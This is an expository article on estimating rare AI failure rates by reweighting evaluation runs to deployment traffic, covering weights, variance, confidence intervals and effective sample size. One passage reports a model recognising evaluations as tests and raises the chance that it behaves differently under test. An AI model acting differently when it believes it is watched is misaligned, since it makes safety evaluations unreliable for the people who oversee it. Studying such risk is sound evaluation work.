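# Unstable Weights and Missing Contexts When Reweighting Rare AI Failure Rates

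## Carrying a failure rate from test runs to deployment traffic

The failure rate of an AI system is the share of its runs that end in a defined kind of failure, such as a harmful answer, a deleted file or a false claim to have searched the web. Before release, developers estimate this rate by counting failures on an evaluation set, which is a collection of test runs. But they want to know the rate in deployment traffic, meaning people's use of the system after release. The two rates can differ severalfold even if developers count every failure correctly, because systems fail more often in some situations than in others, and test sets rarely contain those situations in the same proportions as deployment traffic.

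Reweighting is the usual correction. The evaluator sorts the runs by context, meaning the type of situation in which people use the system (such as a short chat or a long session with tools), and weights each run by how common its context is in deployment relative to the test. A failure in a context twice as common in deployment as in the test counts double. Horvitz and Thompson weighted survey responses in 1952 to correct for unequal chances of selection, and in simulation the same method is called importance sampling.

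Test prompts often differ from deployment traffic on purpose. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe current safety tests as drawing on "a deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs", consisting of prompts that testers wrote by hand, generated, or picked because they were likely to cause trouble. Such prompts help testers find failures, but the failure rate on them doesn't predict the rate users will see.

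*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), an economic model of uneven AI reliability, describes a bridge that alternates spans of 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres long. But someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. The two averages differ only in how they weight the spans. Gans concludes that benchmark averages understate the risk to users. In his model, this follows from the assumption that users' tasks are spread evenly across the whole task landscape, including the gaps in the system's coverage. If users kept mostly to tasks that the system covers well, benchmark averages would overstate their risk.

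### An invented example

Suppose people use an AI assistant in four contexts, and its developer tests it on 10,000 independent runs. In the table, q is a context's share of the evaluation set, p is its share of deployment traffic, and r is its failure rate. The last two columns show r multiplied by each share.

| Context | Test share q | Traffic share p | Failure rate r | Weight p/q | q × r | p × r |
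|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat | 0.600 | 0.50 | 0.0001 | 0.83 | 0.00006 | 0.00005 |
| Coding help | 0.399 | 0.40 | 0.0002 | 1.00 | 0.00008 | 0.00008 |
| Long tool-using sessions | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 80 | 0.00001 | 0.00080 |
| Sessions with attached files | 0 | 0.02 | unknown | undefined | 0 | unknown |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | | | 0.00015 | 0.00093 + unknown |

In 10,000 test runs, the developer can expect about 6,000 short chats, 3,990 coding runs, ten long sessions and no session with an attached file. The raw test failure rate is about 0.00015, or one or two failures in the whole evaluation. In deployment, the three tested contexts contribute 0.00093 to the failure rate, which is about nine failures in every 10,000 uses and six times the raw test rate. Almost all of the difference comes from the long sessions, which make up one test run in a thousand but 8% of traffic and account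 for 0.0008 of the 0.00093. Sessions with attached files add 0.02 times their own failure rate, which is unknown.

### The weight and the two estimates

The importance weight of a context is its share of deployment traffic divided by its share of the evaluation set:

w(c) = p(c) / q(c)

Let n be the number of runs, cᵢ the context of run i, and yᵢ equal to 1 if that run failed and 0 if it did not. The weighted estimate adds up the weights of the failed runs and divides by the number of runs:

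weighted estimate = (1/n) × Σᵢ w(cᵢ) yᵢ

To see why it is right on average, consider a single run. It falls in context c with probability q(c), fails there with probability r(c), and contributes w(c) if it fails. Its expected contribution is therefore

Σ_c q(c) × w(c) × r(c) = Σ_c q(c) × [p(c) / q(c)] × r(c)

= Σ_c p(c) × r(c)

The test shares cancel, leaving the deployment failure rate summed over the contexts that the test can contain. Averaging n runs doesn't change the expectation. The textbook chapter *Importance sampling* derives the identity for discrete cases, and Owen's (2018) lecture slides, *Monte Carlo*, give the version with integrals.

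Suppose the runs split exactly according to the test shares and two of them fail, one short chat and one coding run. The raw rate is 0.0002. The weighted estimate is (0.83 + 1.00) / 10,000, or about 0.00018, which is well below 0.00093 because none of the ten long sessions happened to fail. The weighted estimate is right on average over many repeated evaluations, but a developer usually has only one.

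The self-normalised estimate divides by the sum of all the weights instead of the number of runs:

self-normalised estimate = Σᵢ w(cᵢ) yᵢ / Σᵢ w(cᵢ)

With the same two failures, the denominator is 9,800 and the estimate is about 0.00019. Any constant factor in the weights cancels, so a developer needs only the ratios between types of session. For example, they may know from logs that coding sessions outnumber long tool sessions five to one without knowing what share of all traffic either makes up. This estimate also always lies between 0 and 1, which isn't guaranteed for the weighted estimate. *Importance sampling* notes that it is slightly biased, but the bias shrinks as the number of runs grows.

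Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, use the self-normalised form to turn benchmark results into a score for a given deployment. Their contexts are features of the benchmark items, such as subject or difficulty. They derive theory for the deployment score, but their experiments test only their estimates of accuracy within each context.

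The two estimates also treat traffic missing from the test differently. In the example, the weights add up to 9,800 instead of 10,000 because the test has no runs for the 2% of traffic with attached files. As the number of runs grows, the weighted estimate converges to 0.00093, which amounts to assuming that these sessions never fail. The self-normalised estimate converges to 0.00093 / 0.98, or 0.00095, which amounts to assuming that they fail as often as the rest of the traffic does on average. According to Owen, the weighted estimate needs runs wherever failures occur in traffic, whereas the self-normalised one needs runs wherever there is traffic, whether or not failures occur there.

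### What has to be true

The algebra used a single r(c) for each context, so its first assumption is that the failure rate within a context is the same in test and in deployment. When this holds and only the mix of inputs changes, statisticians call it covariate shift. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) uses this definition and cites Shimodaira (2000) for importance weighting as the remedy.

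Medical researchers have dealt with this assumption for longer. In *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018) ask when the result of a clinical trial holds for patients who were not in it. They require that, among patients with the same measured characteristics, the average outcome under a treatment be the same for participants and non-participants. They call this "strong and untestable", since the trial supplies no outcomes for the non-participants. Outcome data from the target population would allow a check. AI developers have to justify the assumption by argument until release, after which they can compare the forecast failure rate with the observed one.

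One reason to doubt the condition "same context, same rate" is that models can recognise tests. The version of this condition used for trials rules out Hawthorne effects, in which people behave differently because they know they are in a study. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100% of the records from each kind of traditional evaluation as tests, against 5.38% of the records from real conversations. These figures do not prove that the failure rates differ, because a model could recognise a test without behaving differently, but they make the condition hard to take for granted when the context includes obvious signs of a test. The same study separated forecasting errors caused by a changed traffic mix from those caused by an unrealistic test environment. For GPT-5.4 the largest errors came mainly from the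 environment, and reweighting contexts cannot correct errors of that kind.

Contexts can also be too broad, grouping together requests with very different failure rates. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had another model rephrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the system, and estimated the chance of a harmful answer to each version. Rephrasing shifted the estimates by several orders of magnitude. One request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated probability of about one in a million on the model Phi-4, and the worst of its 25 rewrites had 0.19. The worst of 25 rewrites overstates the typical shift, and ordinary requests may well vary less. Even so, the table's 0.0001 for short chats must be an average over many wordings. If testers phrase requests differently from users, the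 average in testing is not the average in traffic, and the first assumption fails even though both groups' conversations are labelled "short chat".

The obvious response is to define contexts more narrowly, by length, language, tools and wording, but this runs into the second assumption, positivity. Positivity requires every context found in deployment traffic to have a non-zero chance of being in the evaluation set. It depends on how the evaluator draws the runs, not on which runs happen to be drawn. Long tool sessions satisfy it, even though more than a third of 1,000-run evaluations would contain none. Sessions with attached files violate it, because no number of runs would produce one. As contexts get narrower, more of them will have no test runs.

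Dahabreh and colleagues show that positivity has to hold only for the characteristics needed to make the first assumption true. If a trial recruited in only a few regions, and region is unrelated to the outcome once other characteristics are known, the investigators can ignore region and apply the result elsewhere. An AI developer could likewise group sessions with attached files with the other contexts if it had good reason to think that attachments don't change how often the system fails. That reason would have to come from knowledge of the system, because the test runs provide no evidence on this question.

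Even careful studies leave out some deployment traffic. Williams and colleagues excluded conversations with file attachments because their pipeline could not process them. They also excluded business, API and coding-agent traffic from their main analysis. They therefore describe their estimates as most representative of the traffic that remained after filtering.

### Weighting outputs instead of contexts

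The same arithmetic works on a model's answers. When a model is sampled many times on the same request, its answers vary, and a harmful one may appear once in 10,000 tries. By Owen's rule of thumb, plain sampling needs about 100/p samples to estimate a rare event's probability p to within a tenth of its value, so a rate of one in 10,000 takes about a million samples.

Angell and colleagues draw the samples from an altered copy of the model instead. They add a vector to the model's internal activations that pushes it towards harmful answers, sample from this less safe version, and weight each answer back:

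weight of an answer = (its probability under the original model) / (its probability under the altered model)

If the altered model is fifty times as likely as the original to write a given harmful answer, that answer gets a weight of one fiftieth. The altered model is the proposal, the distribution an evaluator deliberately samples from instead of the target. On 313 harmful requests and five openly available models, estimates from 1,000 samples of the altered model mostly agreed with estimates from 10,000 direct samples. The comparison left out requests for which the direct samples contained no harmful answer, so it does not test the method on the rarest cases.

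Outputs are in some ways easier to reweight than contexts. Anyone with access to both models' internals can compute the two output probabilities exactly, whereas a context's share of traffic has to come from logs or a guess about future use. Support is also easier to secure. Angell and colleagues can mix the original model into the altered one, which gives every answer the original could write some chance of appearing. An evaluator cannot do this for a context that the test setup cannot reproduce. However, weighting outputs yields only the failure rate for a single request, which is one entry in column r of the table. Calculating a deployment rate also requires the traffic shares, and Angell and colleagues leave the frequency of failures on everyday prompts to future work.

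*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), applies the arithmetic to inputs. The model's answer to each input is fixed, so the only randomness is in which input arrives. The researchers estimated how often inputs from a specified distribution make small language models produce one particular token, or piece of text, with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They sampled inputs that favoured that token, then reweighted the results to match the original distribution. This is the context version of the method, with a test mix chosen to make the rare event more common. The weights are exact because the researchers wrote down the input distribution themselves, but nobody has such a formula for real traffic.

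### Unstable weights and missing support

For rare failures, the correction can break down in two ways, and both affect the invented assistant. The weights for its long tool-using sessions are unstable. Ten runs represent 8% of traffic, so one failure among them adds 80 / 10,000, or 0.008, to the weighted estimate, which is more than eight times the true rate. Its sessions with attached files fall outside the support, the set of contexts that the evaluation set has a non-zero chance of containing, so their weight would be 0.02 divided by zero.

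More testing helps with the long sessions. A million runs from the same mix would include about a thousand of them and around ten failures, and the weighted estimate would usually differ from 0.00093 by no more than about a third. But those runs would still contain no session with an attached file, so the failure rate there would remain unknown. Missing contexts are also harder to notice than large weights. Anyone who computes the weights will see the 80, but a developer will find a context without runs only by comparing the evaluation set with a list of what users actually do.

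## Why one or two failures can decide a weighted estimate

The weighted estimate is right on average, but a single evaluation can be far off. In the invented example, the ten or so long tool-using sessions among 10,000 test runs produce only 0.1 failures on average. Most evaluations will therefore contain none of these failures, and the few that contain one will give an estimate far above the true rate. This calculation excludes sessions with attached files because they have no defined weight.

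### The variance of the weighted estimate

Write R for the deployment failure rate over the tested contexts, which is 0.00093 in the example. A run adds its context's weight to the sum if it fails, so its contribution has mean R. Its mean square is

Σ_c q(c) × r(c) × w(c)² = Σ_c [p(c)² / q(c)] × r(c)

Squaring the weight puts q(c)² in the denominator, and only one of the two factors cancels against the q(c) in front. The variance of a single contribution is this mean square minus R², and averaging n independent runs divides it by n:

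variance = (1/n) × { Σ_c [p(c)² / q(c)] × r(c) − R² }

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) gives the same formula for general distributions. The test shares cancel out of the mean, but each context's part of the variance is still divided by its test share. Making a context ten times rarer in the test therefore leaves the average estimate unchanged but multiplies that context's part of the variance by ten.

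| Context | p² / q | Failure rate r | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat | 0.417 | 0.0001 | 0.00004 |
| Coding help | 0.401 | 0.0002 | 0.00008 |
| Long tool-using sessions | 6.4 | 0.01 | 0.06400 |
| Sum | | | 0.06412 |

R² is less than one millionth, so it has almost no effect on the variance. Dividing 0.06412 by 10,000 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 0.0025, or 2.7 times the rate the developer is trying to measure. Long sessions account for 99.8% of the variance.

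If the developer could draw 10,000 runs from the deployment traffic, every weight would be 1 and the estimate's standard deviation would be about 0.0003. Matching that precision with the test mix in the table would take about 69 times as many runs.

### Usually too low, occasionally far too high

The estimate can't fall below zero, so estimates with a standard deviation of 0.0025 around a rate of 0.00093 can't be scattered evenly on both sides of it. The probability that a test run is a long session and fails is 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. The chance that 10,000 runs contain no such failure is therefore 0.99999^10,000, or about 0.90.

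In those nine evaluations out of ten, only short chats and coding runs can contribute, and the estimate averages 0.00013, about a seventh of the true rate. In roughly 9% of evaluations, exactly one long session fails. That failure adds 0.008 to the estimate, which then averages 0.0081, nearly nine times the true rate. Two or more long sessions fail in about one evaluation in 200. Weighting these outcomes by their probabilities gives the true rate, 0.00093, but almost no single evaluation produces an estimate close to it. The median estimate is 0.0001.

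This distribution is skewed, or lopsided. The usual measure of skewness is 0 for a symmetric distribution and about 3.2 for this one. Nearly all of the skewness comes from the long-session failures, whose number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare independent events. The skewness of a Poisson count is one divided by the square root of its mean, so it depends only on how many of these heavily weighted failures the developer can expect. The expected number here is 0.1, which gives a skewness of 3.2. A million runs from the same mix would raise the expected number to ten and lower the skewness to about 0.3.

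The skew also makes comparisons unreliable. Suppose the developer runs one evaluation on each of two versions of the assistant that fail equally often. About one time in six, exactly one of the two evaluations will include a long-session failure, and the version it tested will look about sixty times worse than the other.

### Why the standard error gives no warning

The obvious safeguard is to report a standard error alongside the estimate. The developer doesn't know the true failure rates, so has to estimate the variance from the test runs:

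estimated variance = (1/n²) × Σᵢ w(cᵢ)² yᵢ − (weighted estimate)² / n

When one short chat and one coding run fail, as in the earlier evaluation, the estimate of 0.00018 has a standard error of 0.00013. A normal 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from −0.00007 to 0.00044. The lower limit is impossible because a failure rate can't be negative, and the upper limit is less than half the true rate.

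A failure in a long session would raise both the estimate and its standard error, so both are too low in an evaluation without such a failure. Across the possible outcomes, the nominal 95% interval contains 0.00093 in only about one evaluation in ten, and in almost all of those a long session happened to fail.

Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the problem is general. They prove that for any tolerance, there is a number of runs by which the estimated variance will very probably have dropped below it. This number depends only on the tolerance, not on how closely the test distribution resembles the target, even though an accurate estimate can need arbitrarily many runs. Their bound on the number is about 10^303 for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem matters in principle but is no use for planning. They also found the problem with far fewer draws. When they sampled from one binomial distribution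 to learn about another, the estimated standard deviation stayed small from the start up to a million draws, even where comparison with the known answer showed that the estimate had not converged.

Another of their examples is closer to the long sessions. The test distribution picks uniformly among N points, while the target distribution puts about half its mass on one of them and spreads the rest evenly. Until that point is drawn, every weight equals one half. The estimate of the target's total mass, which should be 1, is therefore 0.5, and its estimated variance is exactly zero. They devised the example to show the limits of their own check, which uses the largest weight's share of the total, but the standard error fails just as badly here.

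Health statisticians do the same calculation when they adjust death rates for age. Age groups correspond to contexts, and a standard population corresponds to deployment traffic. In *Evaluation of stability of directly standardized rates for sparse data*, Morris, Tan and colleagues (2018) simulated such rates over 19 age groups, 10,000 times per scenario. With five expected events, normal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 87 to 90% of the time, and some had negative lower limits. They judged these intervals unsuitable below 100 events and advised against publishing any standardised rate based on fewer than ten events.

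A threshold of ten events would not protect the developer of the invented assistant. With 70,000 test runs, the developer would expect about ten failures in short chats and coding runs but only 0.7 in long sessions, so about half of such evaluations would contain no long-session failure. Morris and colleagues found that the spread of events over age groups did not affect accuracy. But in their most uneven population, the largest weight was only about ten times the smallest, compared with 96 times here.

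### The bootstrap

Many evaluators use the bootstrap when they distrust normal confidence intervals. They resample the evaluation's runs with replacement many times and recompute the estimate each time. They use the spread of these estimates to approximate how much the estimate would vary if the evaluation were repeated.

Bootstrapping keeps the interval from going below zero, but it can't add a failure that didn't occur in the sample. If none of the ten long sessions failed, none of the redrawn sets will contain a long-session failure, and every recomputed estimate will be as low as the original. If one did fail, about 37% of the redrawn sets leave it out while others include it two or three times, so the interval runs from almost zero to about 0.024. That interval contains the true rate but is too wide to be much use to the developer. Overall, bootstrap intervals also contain the true rate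 in only about one evaluation in ten.

Results for the bootstrap on age-adjusted rates are mixed. Swift (2010), in *A simulation study comparing methods for calculating confidence intervals*, found that an approximate version of the bootstrap was a good competitor to the recommended methods. Fay and Feuer (1997), in *Confidence intervals for directly standardized rates*, judged it less favourably when the study and standard populations have different age structures. Both findings are compatible with the example, because the bootstrap can do well when the observed events include some of the heavily weighted ones but can't account for those events when none are observed.

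### When no run fails

The raw failure rate in the test is 0.00015, so 22% of evaluations with 10,000 runs will contain no failures. The weighted estimate and its standard error are then both zero, and a developer who reports them is claiming to be certain that the assistant never fails. Every bootstrap resample also gives an estimate of zero.

For unweighted counts, the rule of three says that if n runs contain no failure, a one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For 10,000 runs the limit is 0.0003. This is a valid limit on the failure rate in the test mix, where the true rate is 0.00015, but it is wrong by a factor of three as a limit on the deployment rate, because the rule does not account for how few runs came from long sessions.

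Fay and Feuer devised an interval for weighted counts that does account for this. Talih, Anderson and Parker (2022) describe how it is built in *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals*. The interval uses the gamma distribution, a skewed distribution on the positive numbers that also gives the exact limits for an ordinary Poisson count. Let y be the weighted estimate and v the sum of the squared contributions of the observed failures.

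The lower limit is the 5% point of a gamma distribution with mean y and variance v, or zero if there are no failures. For the upper limit, suppose that one more failure had occurred in the worst possible place. Let k be the most that a single failure can add to the estimate, which is the largest weight divided by n. The upper limit is the 95% point of a gamma distribution with mean y + k and variance v + k². (These are one-sided limits. A two-sided 95% interval uses the 2.5% and 97.5% points.)

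When no run fails, y and v are zero and the distribution has mean k and variance k². Its 95% point is k × ln 20, or about 3k. If all weights equal 1, k is 1/n and the upper limit is about 3/n, which is the rule of three. In the example, k is 80 / 10,000 = 0.008 and the upper limit is 0.024, eighty times the unweighted limit.

The figure of 0.024 can also be derived from the rule of three. Ten long sessions without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3/10 in that context. Long sessions make up 8% of traffic, so they could add up to 0.08 × 0.3 = 0.024 to the overall failure rate.

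| Failures in the evaluation | Chance | Weighted estimate | Upper limit, normal | Upper limit, Fay and Feuer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 0 | 0 | 0.024 |
| Only short chats or coding runs (figures for one of each) | 68% | 0.00018 | 0.0004 | 0.024 |
| One long session (figures for one coding failure as well) | 9% | 0.0081 | 0.021 | 0.038 |

The true rate, 0.00093, is below the value in the last column in every row. It is above the normal upper limit in the first two rows, which together cover nine in ten evaluations.

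The interval is wide. Its upper limit of 0.024 is 26 times the true rate, so a developer can't use these runs to show that the assistant fails less than once in 100 uses. Talih and colleagues report that the Fay–Feuer interval is the only gamma-based method that has reached its nominal coverage in every simulated and real setting studied so far, but that it is often too wide. It is conjectured, but not proved, that the method always reaches this coverage. They also caution that such wide intervals have little power to detect a difference between two rates, which is a problem for a developer comparing two versions of a system.

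The Tiwari method gives a shorter interval by spreading the hypothetical extra failure evenly over the groups instead of placing it in the worst one. With three contexts and no failures, this lowers the upper limit from 0.024 to about 0.012. However, the Tiwari limit can fall below the true rate too often. If long sessions really failed 20% of the time, the deployment rate would be about 0.016. Ten long sessions would all succeed about 11% of the time, and in those evaluations the Tiwari limit would be below the true rate. A 95% limit should be below the true rate at most 5% of the time.

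Talih and colleagues found the same weakness in US county death data. When the standard deviation of the weights was more than half their mean, the Tiwari interval and a similar approximation used in US official statistics fell short of 95% coverage in a sizeable share of counties with few deaths. In the invented example, the standard deviation of the three weights is larger than their mean, so the wider interval is the safer choice.

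### How many runs would be enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis also give the number of runs a weighted estimate needs in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For rare events, that number is roughly the exponential of the divergence of the distribution of failures in deployment from the distribution of test runs.

For the assistant the calculation is short. Let a(c) be the share of deployment failures that occur in context c, which is p(c) r(c) / R. Failures within a context are the same in test and deployment by assumption, so a failure in context c is w(c) / R times as likely under the distribution of deployment failures as in a test run. The divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio:

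D = Σ_c a(c) × ln[ w(c) / R ]

Long sessions account for 86.0% of deployment failures, coding help for 8.6% and short chats for 5.4%. With weights of 80, 1.00 and 0.83, D is about 10.74, and its exponential is about 46,000 runs. This equals 1/R, or about 1,075 runs, multiplied by 43, the geometric mean weight of deployment failures. The 1,075 comes from failures being rare, and the factor of 43 comes from looking for them in the wrong mix of contexts.

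At 46,000 runs the developer can still expect only 0.46 long-session failures, and 63% of evaluations would contain none. So 46,000 runs is the scale below which the estimate has little chance of working, but reaching it isn't enough. The theorem requires a margin above the threshold that grows with the spread of the log weights, which is large here because the weights fall into two very different groups. Chatterjee and Diaconis note that they did not try to find tight error bounds.

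Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) later proved a sharper result in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. As failures become rarer and the number of runs grows, the weighted estimate converges to the true rate, in relative terms, if and only if the weight of a failure drawn at random from deployment, divided by nR, shrinks to zero in probability.

The ratio is how much one such failure would add to the estimate, as a multiple of the true rate. For a long session in the 10,000-run evaluation, it is 80 / 9.3, or 8.6, so a single failure made the estimate nearly nine times too high.

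| Runs | Expected long-session failures | Chance of none | One such failure adds (× true rate) | Standard deviation (× true rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 8.6 | 2.7 |
| 46,000 | 0.46 | 63% | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | under 0.01% | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 7,400,000 | 74 | practically 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The variance gives a somewhat higher threshold than the divergence, about 74,000 runs, at which the standard deviation equals the true rate. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), a paper on sampling rare events, explains the difference. The variance averages squared weights, so rare, very large weights dominate it, whereas the divergence averages the logarithms of the weights, which reduces the influence of the large ones. The divergence never gives the higher threshold, and the gap between the two can be arbitrarily large. In the example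 they agree to within a factor of two because most deployment failures carry the same weight.

All these calculations need the failure rates that the evaluation is supposed to find. Chatterjee and Diaconis concede that their theory is possibly "not very useful from a practical point of view" for that reason. The condition from Beh and colleagues is easier to check before testing. It requires the weights of typical deployment failures to be small compared with nR, the number of failures that n runs of real traffic would produce. A developer who hopes to show a failure rate of one in 1,000 with 10,000 runs would compare the weights with ten. If a context that might plausibly fail has a weight of 80, the developer can reject the plan before running any tests.

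### A test against direct counts

An invented example can show only what is mathematically possible. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested reweighting on a real language model, Qwen3-8B, in cases where they could also measure the failure rate directly. They asked versions of the model to write code and counted the insecure or faulty answers, using up to 200,000 runs for the rarest failures.

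To estimate the failure rate with less sampling, they weighted outputs as Angell and colleagues did. They drew 1,024 answers from a model altered to fail more often and labelled each as a failure or a success. A failing answer that the altered model rarely writes has the same role here as the long session.

Reweighting did well on the 29 targets (a target is one version of the model on one task) that asked only for a short expression. Failures on these targets took a single form, and the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.35. The other 12 targets asked for whole functions from CWEval, a benchmark that runs security tests on the code. Failures on these took several forms, and the altered model did not always produce the right ones. The researchers measured this by *coverage*, the share of failing programs in the direct count that also appeared among the altered model's failures.

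| Coverage | Direct failure rate | Failures in direct count | Weighted estimate ÷ direct rate | Bootstrap 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.00012 | 21 | 0.013 | 0.0082 to 0.02 |
| 0.00 | 0.00010 | 5 | 11 | 0.19 to 52 |
| 0.12 | 0.00008 | 8 | 0.041 | 0.021 to 0.091 |
| 0.61 | 0.0011 | 23 | 4.56 | 0.79 to 13 |
| 0.82 | 0.014 | 72 | 1.28 | 0.65 to 2.36 |
| 0.90 | 0.0039 | 20 | 1.32 | 0.85 to 2.11 |
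| 0.94 | 0.00009 | 18 | 0.80 | 0.50 to 1.33 |
| 0.96 | 0.0043 | 25 | 1.37 | 0.82 to 2.31 |
| 0.97 | 0.00019 | 29 | 1.08 | 0.58 to 1.91 |
| 0.99 | 0.029 | 148 | 1.02 | 0.82 to 1.26 |
| 1.00 | 0.0072 | 37 | 0.94 | 0.66 to 1.36 |
| 1.00 | 0.0081 | 83 | 1.05 | 0.81 to 1.37 |

Every estimate with coverage above 0.9 came within 40% of the direct rate, but with no coverage, one estimate was about 77 times too low and another was 11 times too high. The high one is the 9% case of the invented example, in which a rare failure with a large weight appeared once and accounted for most of the estimate. Its direct rate is uncertain because it rests on only five failures, but not uncertain enough to explain an elevenfold gap.

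Rarity alone doesn't explain the misses. One well-covered target had a failure rate of 0.00009, as low as the rates for the poorly covered targets, but its estimate was 0.80 times the direct rate.

The bootstrap intervals behaved as expected from the arithmetic. For the target whose estimate was 77 times too low, the interval's upper end was only 0.02 times the direct rate. The researchers say that these intervals "cannot cover failure forms absent from a batch".

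Having many failures in the sample did not help either. In the same case, the altered model failed 309 times in 1,024 runs, but none of those failures matched any of the 21 in the direct count, and the estimate was useless. The same 309 failures gave an estimate within a third of the direct rate for an earlier version of the model, for which coverage was 0.90.

In the two other poorly covered cases the task was to convert a file from one format to another without running malicious code hidden in it. Every failure in the direct counts had the same form. The program used the safe loading function, but did not catch the error which that function raises on a malicious file. The altered model failed about 90 times in each batch, and its failures were nearly all other programs, such as ones that call the unsafe function. (A program that merely fails to catch the error doesn't demonstrate a security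 hole, so the benchmark's own definition of failure is debatable here. The mismatch between the two sets of failures is real either way.)

Making the altered model fail even more often did not fix this. In a separate experiment with 35 targets, Reichherzer and colleagues moved the altered model further from the original in steps. At one step, all 35 estimates were within a factor of three of the direct counts, but for one target a single answer supplied 99.1% of the estimate. At the next step, that answer did not appear among the 1,024 runs, and the estimate fell to a factor of 283 below the direct count. The median error over all targets was only a factor of 1.33, so a summary of typical accuracy would have hidden this large error. The experiment used one random seed, and a repeat might miss a different answer or none.

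The headline results come from a different estimate, which extrapolates from the altered model's failure rate to the original's. The weighted estimate serves as a cross-check. The extrapolated estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of 41 targets. It assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line between the two models, and it was off by up to a factor of eight where that assumption failed. On the well-covered functions, the weighted estimates were usually closer than the extrapolated ones.

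The choice between the two depends on coverage, and the researchers could compute coverage only because they had already counted the failures directly. In the table's worst case, an auditor with only the 1,024 runs would see plenty of failures and a narrow interval.

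## Effective sample size and what it misses

Evaluators who reweight usually check for unstable weights with a single number, the effective sample size. This is the number of equally weighted runs that would give about the same precision as the weighted ones. The usual formula needs only the weights:

effective sample size = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

Here wᵢ is the weight of run i. If all the weights are equal, the formula gives n, the actual number of runs. If one run has almost all the weight, it gives a number close to 1.

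Suppose the 10,000 runs in the invented example split exactly according to the test shares. The weights add up to 9,800 and their squares to about 72,200, of which the ten long tool-using sessions contribute 64,000. This gives an effective sample size of about 1,330. For the failure rate, that figure is too high by a factor of nine, because the weighted estimate is only as precise as a plain count of failures in about 145 draws from deployment traffic.

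Survey statisticians usually credit the formula to Leslie Kish, who used it to express how much precision a survey loses when its respondents have unequal weights. In importance sampling it goes back to a technical report that Kong wrote in 1992. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, retrace Kong's derivation and estimate that thousands of publications use the result. Liu and Chen gave an equivalent form in 1995, using the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean:

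effective sample size = n / (1 + CV²)

The CV in the example is about 2.55, so 1 + CV² is about 7.5 and the formula again gives 1,330.

### How the failures drop out of the formula

Kong's definition of effective sample size depends on the outcome. He defined the effective sample size as n times the variance of an estimate from n draws of the target distribution, divided by the variance of the weighted estimate from n runs. Computing these variances requires already knowing the failure rates, so he approximated them.

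With many runs, the variance of the self-normalised estimate is about

(1/n) × average of [w × (y − R)²]

The average is over deployment traffic, y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, R is the deployment failure rate, and the weights have a mean of 1 over the test runs. Kong's approximation replaces the average of the weight times (y − R)² with the average weight times the average of (y − R)². That second average is the variance of a single draw from deployment traffic, so it cancels in the comparison with direct sampling. This leaves an effective sample size of n divided by the average weight in deployment traffic, and it doesn't depend on which runs failed.

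The approximation is harmless if the weights are unrelated to the outcome. Kong, Liu and Wong said in 1994 that they could not guarantee that the term they dropped was small. Elvira and colleagues looked for a published derivation of the final step to the familiar formula and found only a 2010 blog post by one of them, Robert.

For rare failures the dropped term matters most. Because R is tiny, (y − R)² is almost 1 for a failure and almost 0 for a success, so only the failures count. The failure-specific effective sample size, which applies Kong's definition to the failure rate itself, is therefore approximately

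n / (average weight of a deployment failure)

while the usual formula amounts to

n / (average weight of a deployment use)

Long sessions make up 8% of deployment uses but 86% of deployment failures. The average use has a weight of about 7.5, but the average failure has a weight of about 69 because 86% of failures have a weight of 80 and the rest have weights close to 1. Dividing 10,000 by 69 gives 145.

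The usual formula gives an effective sample size of 1,330 regardless of which of the three tested contexts fail. The failure-specific version would agree to within a few per cent if all three failed equally often. It would give 125 if only long sessions failed and 12,000 if only short chats failed. The last figure is more than the number of runs because the test contains more short chats than the same number of real uses would.

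Elvira and colleagues also discuss a derivation by Owen in which the usual formula is exact. It assumes that the weights are fixed in advance and that every run's outcome has the same variance. Failures violate the second assumption because the variance of a single outcome is about 0.01 in a long session and 0.0001 in a short chat. The long sessions, which have the largest weights, therefore also have the noisiest outcomes.

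The formula can also be too low, so a low value doesn't prove that the weighted estimate has failed. The formula never gives more than n, although a well-chosen proposal can beat direct sampling. If every failing answer is fifty times as likely under an altered model as under the original, each run of the altered model is worth fifty direct draws for estimating the failure rate, but the formula cannot show this gain. Elvira and colleagues compared the formula with the true effective sample size when estimating the mean of a normal distribution. The formula was always too high when the proposal had the wrong mean, and the gap widened as the mismatch grew. When the proposal had the wrong spread, the formula was sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

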